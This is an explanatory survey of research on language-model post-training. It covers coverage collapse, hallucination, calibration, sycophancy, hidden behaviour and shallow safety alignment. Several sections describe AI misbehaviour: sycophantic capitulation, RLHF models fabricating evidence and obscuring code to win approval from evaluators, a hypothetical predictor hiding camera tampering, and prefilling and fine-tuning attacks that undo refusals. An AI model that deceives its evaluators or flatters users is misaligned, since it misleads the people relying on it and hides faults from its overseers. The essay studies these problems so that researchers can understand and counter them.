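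Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because the two models for which this worked started with success rates of 0.5% and 3.9%. A model they had trained to avoid the correct AIME answer stayed at 0% even with step-by-step rewards, although it learned to earn partial credit. The partial credit also relied on a known solution to one problem, and developers often don't have one. Rewarding close answers can also teach a model to give close answers instead of exact ones. The model with the planted quotation learned the exact wording less well with the edit-based reward than with the all-or-nothing one.

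### How training can lose a good answer

A model can also start with good coverage and lose it, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They study REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO. In its simplest form, REINFORCE adjusts the strength of each response by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

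Suppose the best response has a probability of 20% and a reward of 1, while a decent one has a probability of 50% and a reward of 0.9. Thousands of responses with a reward of 0 share the remaining 30%. The average reward is 0.65, so the first update strengthens the best response by 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 and the decent one by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the decent response's larger gain makes the best one slightly less likely, even though the average reward rises.

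Huang and colleagues construct a case where this kind of loss becomes extreme. The base model gives the best response at least one time in six, but training makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. Progress then stalls for a very long time because the update for a response shrinks with its probability. Best-of-N would find the best response within a handful of samples from the base model.

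A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to approach the highest possible reward, and a weak penalty strongly counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become extremely rare.

Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the current policy. If every round reached its target exactly, the policy after t rounds would be proportional to

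π0(y) × exp(t × r(y) / β)

Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same target policy as one round at β = 0.1, but they approach it in smaller steps, none of which makes the best response less likely. After t rounds, the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most β log C / t, where C is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best response. If C is 6 and β is 1, the shortfall is below 0.1 after 18 rounds. Real training only approximates each round's target, but Huang and colleagues prove that if the approximation is close enough, the best response stays at least half as likely as under the base model for most prompts.

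*ProRL* also resets its reference model. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers found that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow down learning. The theory suggests a further benefit, but the full guarantees cover only simplified versions of PPO, GRPO and related methods, with fixed features. The number of samples these guarantees require also grows with C, so resets can protect good answers that the base model already gives but can't supply missing ones.

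Restarting the policy itself lowered the success rate in an experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. When they divided each run's budget among eight fresh starts from the base model, only 3 of 10 runs succeeded, compared with 9 of 10 without dividing it, because each restart discarded what the policy had learned.

### Fine-tuning that keeps rare answers

Supervised fine-tuning can add good answers, as Qu's demonstrations did, but it can also make other good answers rarer. Standard fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of every example, including those the model already produces easily, and this lowers the probability of other answers. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the model's loss on each example before fine-tuning. At each step, developers leave out the examples in the batch whose loss has fallen most since then, and train on the rest.

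The first test of the idea was finding a route through a graph. Each graph had eight valid routes. Pretraining taught the model all eight equally, and fine-tuning then taught it to choose one. Standard fine-tuning gave the lowest cross-entropy and the best results on a single attempt. Leaving out examples that the model had already learned gave worse results on one attempt but much better results on eight attempts.

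Malladi and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on several math and code datasets. TailSFT improved pass@16 in 15 of 18 comparisons with standard fine-tuning. The largest gain, from 24% to 41%, was on a test of predicting a program's output. Results on a single attempt were mixed, and on one coding test TailSFT lowered pass@16 from 86% to 83%.

The TailSFT models, which had better coverage, also did better after reinforcement learning. After GRPO with four responses per prompt, they were more accurate on a single attempt in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the TailSFT model improved from 51% to 73.5%, while the other model improved from 53% to 69.6%. A developer who compared the two models' single-attempt accuracy on these problems before reinforcement learning would have chosen the one that was less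 accurate afterward.

TailSFT helps most reliably when standard fine-tuning would reduce coverage on problems that the base model can sometimes solve. The researchers estimated a net loss of this kind in 11 comparisons. TailSFT improved coverage in 10 of them and left it about the same in the other. These results all come from one base model, so they don't show how well the method works on larger ones.

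### What carries over to human preferences

Preference learning usually gives more detailed feedback than a pass-or-fail check, because a reward model scores every response. Suppose an assistant almost never cites a source but sometimes names the organisation that published a figure. If the reward model scores those answers higher, training makes them more common, and full citations may start to appear among them. A policy can therefore improve before it has written a very good answer, as long as each step towards one earns a higher score.

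The basic limits still apply. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu note that their lower bound applies to queries to a learned reward model as well as to a perfect checker. Coverage collapse can also occur with graded scores, because Huang and colleagues' analysis covers any reward within a fixed range. Assistants often have many acceptable ways to answer and only a few excellent ones, as in the example where the decent response crowded out the best one. But these researchers did not measure how often this happens with human preferences.

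A reward model may also have little evidence about rare answers. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between about 130,000 and 300,000 responses. If a model produces a certain kind of answer once in a million responses, a collection of that size will probably contain none. The reward model's score for such an answer then depends on what it learned from comparisons of other answers. People can add the missing examples by writing demonstrations or by comparing responses from other models. Such comparisons also let DPO learn from answers that its own policy would hardly ever produce.

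Resetting the reference model is riskier when the score comes from a reward model, because repeated resets have the same effect as lowering β, which amplifies errors in the score. In the version of the bridge example with an invented source, the target policy after ten rounds at β = 1 would cite that source almost every time.

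## Does preference learning correct what the pretrained model has wrong?

An assistant may get a treaty's date wrong for any of three reasons. The model may not have learned the right date, because its training texts were wrong or omitted it. It may have learned the right date but still write the wrong one, perhaps because the wrong one is more common on the web. Or it may state a weak guess as if it were certain.

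A rater sees only the answer. If they look up a date, they can mark down an answer that gets it wrong, but they can't tell whether the model learned the wrong date or learned the right one and didn't write it. Wrong confidence is harder to detect. An assistant that says it is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten, so the rater would need many such answers to check the 90% figure. A rater who looks nothing up may miss all of these faults.

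Ratings also correct some errors more easily than others. If the model already knows the relevant facts, scoring true answers higher on some questions may lead it to answer other questions truthfully too. But correcting the date of one treaty doesn't help the model with the next treaty if it never learned the dates.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's base and tuned versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so RLHF added little knowledge there. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, the base version was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF GPT-4 was much better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through the same tuning process, so GPT-4 had probably learned truths in pretraining that it didn't give as answers until it was tuned. More pretraining can also correct false beliefs directly. An OpenAI researcher told Fortune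 (2023) that GPT-4's greater accuracy seemed to come partly from its size and the larger amount of data.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every training text were true.

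Their proof compares writing statements with the simpler task of judging them. A classifier sees a mixture of statements, half drawn from the true training data and half picked evenly from all plausible errors, and has to say which are valid. Any language model can serve as this classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

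generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold with the total that the data give them.

The classifier can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts a share s of the errors, the model gave each of those errors a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so it produces them with a total probability of at least s. If the classifier rejects valid statements that make up a share v of the data, the model puts at least v − δ of its probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, and errors make up the rest. Adding the error probabilities from the two cases gives the bound, because the classification error rate is (s + v)/2.

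Suppose the model is asked for the birthday of a person it knows nothing about, and it must answer with a date. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, for an error rate of one half. By the bound, the model must then be wrong at least 99.7% of the time. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

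For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate the overall error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how often the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, which lower this minimum to about 18% for a calibrated model with 100 million training examples. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this error rate, so the estimate is close to the best possible.

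A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly. Its δ would be large, and the pretraining loss drives δ towards zero, because a model whose total is too high or too low can reduce its loss by rescaling. Fitting the data well therefore leads to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. The second stage could in principle remove it by teaching the model to decline to answer.

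The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text does contain errors, and the model can copy them. *Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation in an earlier version of the theory, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024. That version defined a fact as anything the source documents might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something true that Wikipedia left out. The 2025 proof instead starts by separating valid statements from errors. Some errors are also unrelated to missing facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

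### Grading that rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score each answer from 1 to 10, and under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with invented details.

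"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 0.9. This is the same threshold rule the clinic used, with the deduction for a wrong answer in place of the harm from a false alarm.

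Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't train models under both kinds of grading to measure the effect. Their argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards, which often gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, 0. Human comparisons needn't have this flaw, since a rater can rank "I don't know" above a false date. But a rater who can't check the date may well prefer it to "I don't know" because it is more specific.

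### Confidence before and after tuning

Calibration can also get worse in the second stage. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report that compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options A to D with how often each option was right. The probabilities matched these frequencies closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

The formula for the best policy predicts some of this. Suppose a base model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.7, that answer is right 70% of the time, and the reward model scores it higher by 1. At β = 0.25, the policy gives that answer 99% of the time. This is sensible, because always giving the likelier answer is right 70% of the time, while sampling according to the base model's probabilities is right only 58% of the time. But the policy's probability is no longer a reliable measure of confidence, since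 it is 99% for an answer that is right 70% of the time.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The paper sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands and averaged the gap between the probability and the share of correct answers. This average is the expected calibration error, and 0 is perfect. The tuned models in the table answered in their usual chat format.

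| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

After tuning, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated. The chat format accounts for only about 0.03 of the average increase of 0.16 in calibration error, and tuning accounts for the rest. Tuned models also did worse on average when the researchers asked how sure they were of each option in turn, as a percentage, with a calibration error of 0.61 compared with 0.39 for the base models.

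In one experiment, tuned models were shown the same answers either as their own replies or as text the user had written. Their confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how they were asked for it. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

The large improvement from a change of wording suggests that some of the information survives tuning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It identifies a direction in a base model's internal activity that tracks confidence, and shows that adding this direction to the tuned version changes the confidence stated in its answers in all three model families tested. Some overconfidence may therefore come from a failure to express information the model still has. *BaseCal* (2026) uses the same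 idea to correct overconfidence, recovering the base model's better calibration from the tuned model's internal states.

It is less clear which training step makes calibration worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B and finds that the one trained with DPO is badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning are better calibrated. It attributes this to the loss, since next-token prediction uses a proper scoring rule and DPO doesn't. But *BaseCal* cites earlier work that found overconfidence after instruction tuning as well as after RLHF, so using a proper scoring rule doesn't always prevent it. The fine-tuning examples may be worded more confidently than the model's knowledge justifies.

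Developers can also make calibration part of the reward. *CALIBER* (2026) has models state their confidence before and after reasoning, and rewards them for correct answers and for the accuracy of both confidence statements. It compares well with similar methods on models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration suffers mainly because developers seldom measure it. But computing a reward like CALIBER's requires knowing which answers were right, and ordinary preference data don't record that.

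### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user responded to its correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

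To find out whether raters encourage models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful. They then fitted a model to predict raters' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful responses.

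A six-point preference for agreement can have a large effect after optimisation. If raters choose the agreeing response 56% of the time, its Bradley–Terry lead is 0.24, and at β = 0.1 the log-odds rule multiplies its odds against the other response by 11. An equally strong preference for truth would cancel this effect when the user is mistaken, but only if raters notice the mistake. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the preference model for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

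Preference learning can't be the only source of sycophancy, because sycophancy can appear before that stage. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount the history of this finding in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Perez and others reported that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions a user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But a 2023 rerun of one of those tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy.

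*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it after each stage of three open pipelines: SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The table gives the average of the three models on each test.

| Behaviour | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
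| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates or spares the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the increase in the last two rows. Even reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards (RLVR) may contribute, since Olmo 3's agreement with opinions rose another 12 points between preference training and release, when it went through RLVR.

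These results show that sycophancy would remain without preference training, but they don't rule out human preferences as a cause. If some fine-tuning examples came from assistants that had learned from preferences, supervised fine-tuning could pass on any sycophancy those assistants had learned. The three pipelines also used DPO or a closely related method, so the results may not carry over to heavy optimisation against a reward model. Commercial assistants can become more flattering after release. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for this reason (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

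### Firm answers and easily moved ones

Yao and colleagues point out that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, depends both on how strongly the model favours that answer without the suggestion and on how much weight it gives the suggestion. Suppose a user's suggestion lowers the log odds of the correct answer by 2. A model that started with log odds of 1 will switch, and one that started at 4 won't, although the suggestion moved both by the same amount. Tuning made models' initial preferences two to twenty times stronger on this scale, so they changed their answers less often when a suggestion came with the question, without giving the suggestion less weight.

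Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every base model was already influenced by claims in the prompt, and more by a professor's than by an unreliable stranger's. Tuning mostly kept the order of the sources and often widened the differences. Giving in to a user's objections, however, mainly came with tuning. When the user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answers, while tuned models often dropped them. When the user named a wrong alternative after a correct answer, tuned models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. For Tülu 3, giving in to a bare objection was most common after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced it. For OLMo 2, it increased at every stage.

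By contrast, Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models and found that most lines were already inclined to give in to users in conversation before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, this tendency rose sharply when developers added instructions to the midtraining data. Post-training then raised or lowered it, usually modestly.

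Differences in method may explain why these studies disagree. Huang and Cai asked moral questions and wrote the model's first answer themselves, so the model was abandoning an answer it might never have given. Yang and colleagues, whose base models gave in most often, had another model write rebuttals with reasons and citations. Yao and colleagues let each model choose its own answer to a factual question. In their test that separated base from tuned models most clearly, they objected to that answer without giving a reason. A base model could give in to an argument, or drop an answer someone else supplied, and still keep its own answer when a user merely doubts it.

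Huang and Cai also found that post-training largely determines which questions a model gives in on under pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, they first predicted these questions from how its earlier checkpoints behaved without pressure. Adding the DPO checkpoint's behaviour under pressure removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding the behaviour of a model with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%. So two assistants can be equally sycophantic on average but fail on different questions, and developers can learn little from testing one about where the other will fail.

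### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Someone who knows the truth and has time to check can easily spot a sycophantic answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had to judge difficult answers quickly. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

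The researchers trained the reading model with PPO in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model was fitted to judgments of similar arguments, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

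After training, people approved of the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Among questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the reading task with the first reward, from 47% to 70% with the second, and from 30% to 48% in programming. On the reading task with the first reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance.

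After training, the reading model produced more convincing fabricated evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

Unlike in ordinary over-optimisation, people's own ratings rose too, so a developer relying on them would have believed that training had worked. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness rose and the model's wrong answers misled people far less. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. More time or better tools might also have protected the evaluators, but the experiments didn't vary either.

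### What the predictor knows and what a person would believe

Wen's models may have had no information that their answers were wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a case where the model has information that people lack. One part of their imagined system predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and another part searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looked fine whatever had happened, but the predictor would have to represent the tampering to predict the footage correctly.

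Christiano and colleagues define the challenge as training the model to report the information it has about events off screen. Developers could add a reporter, a second network that takes the model's internal state as input and outputs answers to questions, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. Following the two-stage pattern, they would train the reporter on people's answers in situations people understand.

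Two different reporters would fit those judgments. A direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's state and reports it. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and reports that instead. If people label 10,000 situations correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, and 10,000 more situations of the same kind wouldn't separate them. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, in which case the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If tampering fooled the people who wrote some of the labels, the simulator fits the training data better than the translator.

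Developers could try to penalize the simulator by rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a simulator would use little of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to this proposal. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary a great deal without revealing anything the person couldn't have guessed.

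Training might not produce a human simulator, even though one would score well. Training changes a network in small steps, and the result depends on which solution is easier to learn. If the predictor represents the diamond simply, as Wentworth's natural abstractions would suggest, the translator might be easier to learn. But nobody could confirm this by looking at more ratings.

Inspecting a model's internal activity can also fail to reveal its errors. Wen and colleagues tried a method that uses this activity to detect flawed programs. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs, but did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. This may mean only that the RLHF model had no internal representation of the errors.

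### Taking one's own output as evidence

A predictor can be perfectly accurate about its training data and still make mistakes when it acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens when the people who produced the data knew something that isn't in the data.

Suppose a model learns from doctors' notes that leave out a test result the doctors had seen. The doctors prescribed an antibiotic for every bacterial infection and rest for every viral one, and half the infections were of each kind. Anyone who reads "antibiotic" in these notes can correctly infer that the infection was bacterial, and a good predictor learns to do the same.

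Now the model has to write the notes for a new patient, without a test result. It prescribes the antibiotic with probability 0.5, as the data suggest. Having written "antibiotic", it continues as if a doctor who had seen the test had written it, and describes the infection as bacterial with near certainty. The true chance is still one half, because the model's own random choice carries no information about the patient. In the notation of causal inference,

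P(bacterial | antibiotic) = 1, but P(bacterial | do(antibiotic)) = 0.5

The "do" marks an action imposed from outside, in this case the model's own choice. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken inference a delusion. More notes of the same kind wouldn't fix it, because the first probability is correct for the notes.

Ortega and colleagues propose treating a model's past actions as interventions, so that the model learns about the situation only from what happens afterwards. This requires either a causal model of the task or a different kind of training, in which a teacher shows what the right action would have been in the situation the model has reached. The problem doesn't arise if the data include everything that influenced both the actions and the outcomes, and they expect many tasks to be largely unaffected.

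Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an effect that looks similar, in which a model is more confident in an answer when it appears to have written the same words itself. But their experiment doesn't test whether hidden information in the training data causes this.

Preference learning can help here if it scores what the model itself writes. A rater who knows that nobody has tested the patient can mark down a confident diagnosis and prefer a note that asks for a test. Offline training on doctors' notes doesn't correct the model this way, because every doctor who wrote "antibiotic" in them had seen a test result. A rater who sees only the model's finished note can't correct it either, because they can't distinguish it from a note by a doctor who had seen the result.

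## Does preference learning remove unwanted behaviour or only make it rarer?

A base model can write insults, false claims and instructions for crimes, because its training text contains them. After preference learning, it rarely does. Training may have removed the ability or only made the model less likely to use it. The log-odds rule suggests the second, because the best policy keeps some probability on everything the reference model might write. But the rule describes only output probabilities, and a real network may not reach the best policy.

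Researchers have looked for three signs that a behaviour remains after preference learning: a little further training quickly brings it back, the internal components that produced it survive, and preference learning has changed little beyond the first words of a response. None of these signs is conclusive by itself. Networks can learn quickly, so a behaviour that returns may be newly learned. Components that survive may have other uses, since a model needs some internal representation of insults just to recognise one.

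### Toxic text after DPO

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the surviving components in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its value vector, to the model's running internal state, which makes some tokens more likely and others less. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from this internal state, then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the classifier's "toxic" direction. Many of these neurons promoted swear words or insults.

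Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and about 6,000 pairs were enough. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet training had hardly changed the weights, including the toxic value vectors. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less strongly. When the researchers made just seven of those neurons easier to activate, the score rose back to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

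*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Lee co-wrote, corrects part of this account. The researchers took four untuned models and set chosen groups of neurons to the activity they had after DPO. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the internal state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, which left a net reduction.

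The two results are compatible, because strengthening a few toxic neurons can make a model toxic even if DPO didn't work mainly by weakening them. The seven-neuron test is also weaker evidence than it looks, since strengthening those neurons might make any model more toxic. There is firmer evidence that DPO left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged in all four models. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is the reason.

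### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The Llama chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When they made the base models start with a short refusal, the share of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2–16% for Llama and from 85% to 1–14% for Gemma. The base models had already learned in pretraining that a text that starts with a refusal seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing how responses begin.

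Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between chat models and their base models at every token of a set of harmful answers, and found that it was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Suppose a base model has an 80% chance of starting a harmful answer and a 90% chance of finishing one it has started, for an overall chance of 72%. If training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% but doesn't change the chance of finishing, the overall chance drops to 0.09%. But if anything causes the model to start such an answer, it will still finish it 90% of the time. The Llama chat model behaved somewhat like this. After the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and after 40 tokens, in 57%.

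Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example responses don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the policy soon learns to open with a refusal, so it rarely writes the harmful continuations that the reward model would penalise, and training has little chance to discourage them.

Two later papers attribute the problem to the training loss. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest of it well, so training mainly changes its predictions of the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO share this weakness because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive most of the training signal.

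*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found, however, that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the responses get longer. The signal is weak in the tokens of the response but strong when researchers insert one of the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A model may therefore continue a harmful response even when its internal state distinguishes it from a harmless one.

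Further training can easily reverse a change that affects only a few tokens. After six training steps on harmful examples, the Llama chat model's harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its probabilities changed most at the first tokens. Six steps are too few to teach a model much about crime, so the content of those answers almost certainly came from pretraining. Harmless training can also weaken refusals. Teaching the Llama model to summarise conversations raised its harmful response rate to 23.4%, but the same training barely affected Gemma.

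### Training that reaches deeper

Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which a response starts to answer a harmful request, for up to 100 tokens, and then breaks off and refuses. Neither human writers nor the model would normally produce such examples, because they read oddly. After this training, the model continued a harmful answer in only 2.8% of cases when given its first five tokens, and in 4.5% when given the first 40. The success rates of two other kinds of attack, measured on the same set of requests, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate in a general test of quality fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But people could still undo its refusals by training it on harmful examples.

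To address that problem, the researchers limited how far later fine-tuning could change the first five tokens. Training on harmful examples then raised the Llama model's harmful rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Training on summaries raised it to 3.2%, compared with 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good as those from ordinary fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this limit on its customers, but nobody could impose it on someone who has a copy of the weights.

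Newer methods also spread the effect over more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request and make a decision before it replies. The changes from training extend over the whole assessment, peak near the decision and then fade. Overwriting the decision in the paper's test made replies safer or less safe, so safety still depends partly on one early choice, although the paper presents the method as removing the single point of attack.

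### Does the larger dataset win?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general reason why safety training might be fragile, starting from the link between prediction and compression. A good code gives short labels to likely texts, and a token with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits. Minimising the prediction loss is therefore the same as compressing the training data as much as possible.

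Suppose a model of limited size has to compress a million pretraining texts and a thousand texts about how to behave. Adding a thousandth of a bit to every pretraining text costs 1,000 bits in total, and so does adding a whole bit to every text about behaviour. If new data arrive and something has to give, the total stays lowest when the small dataset takes most of the damage. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for a small amount of new data. Up to a constant factor,

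damage to the small dataset ≈ k × damage to the large dataset

where k is the size of the large dataset divided by the size of the small one. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the weaker spring stretches more.

The proof assumes a particular distribution of probabilities over texts, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also treats the model as fitted to all three datasets together. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss covers only the new data, so it doesn't reward the model for continuing to compress the pretraining text. The theorem may still describe real fine-tuning, but the proof doesn't establish that it does.

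Their experiments use supervised fine-tuning to test two predictions. One is that models resist moving away from pretraining. The researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each version on text generated by another. Training a later version on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.167 when moving from the third version back to the first and 0.235 when moving from the first to the third. In some other cases the two losses were almost equal. The two directions also used different text, so part of the difference may come from how predictable each version's writing was.

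The other prediction is that a model moved further from its pretrained behaviour will revert faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples did better at first but got worse faster, then levelled off. Among models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of one small model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

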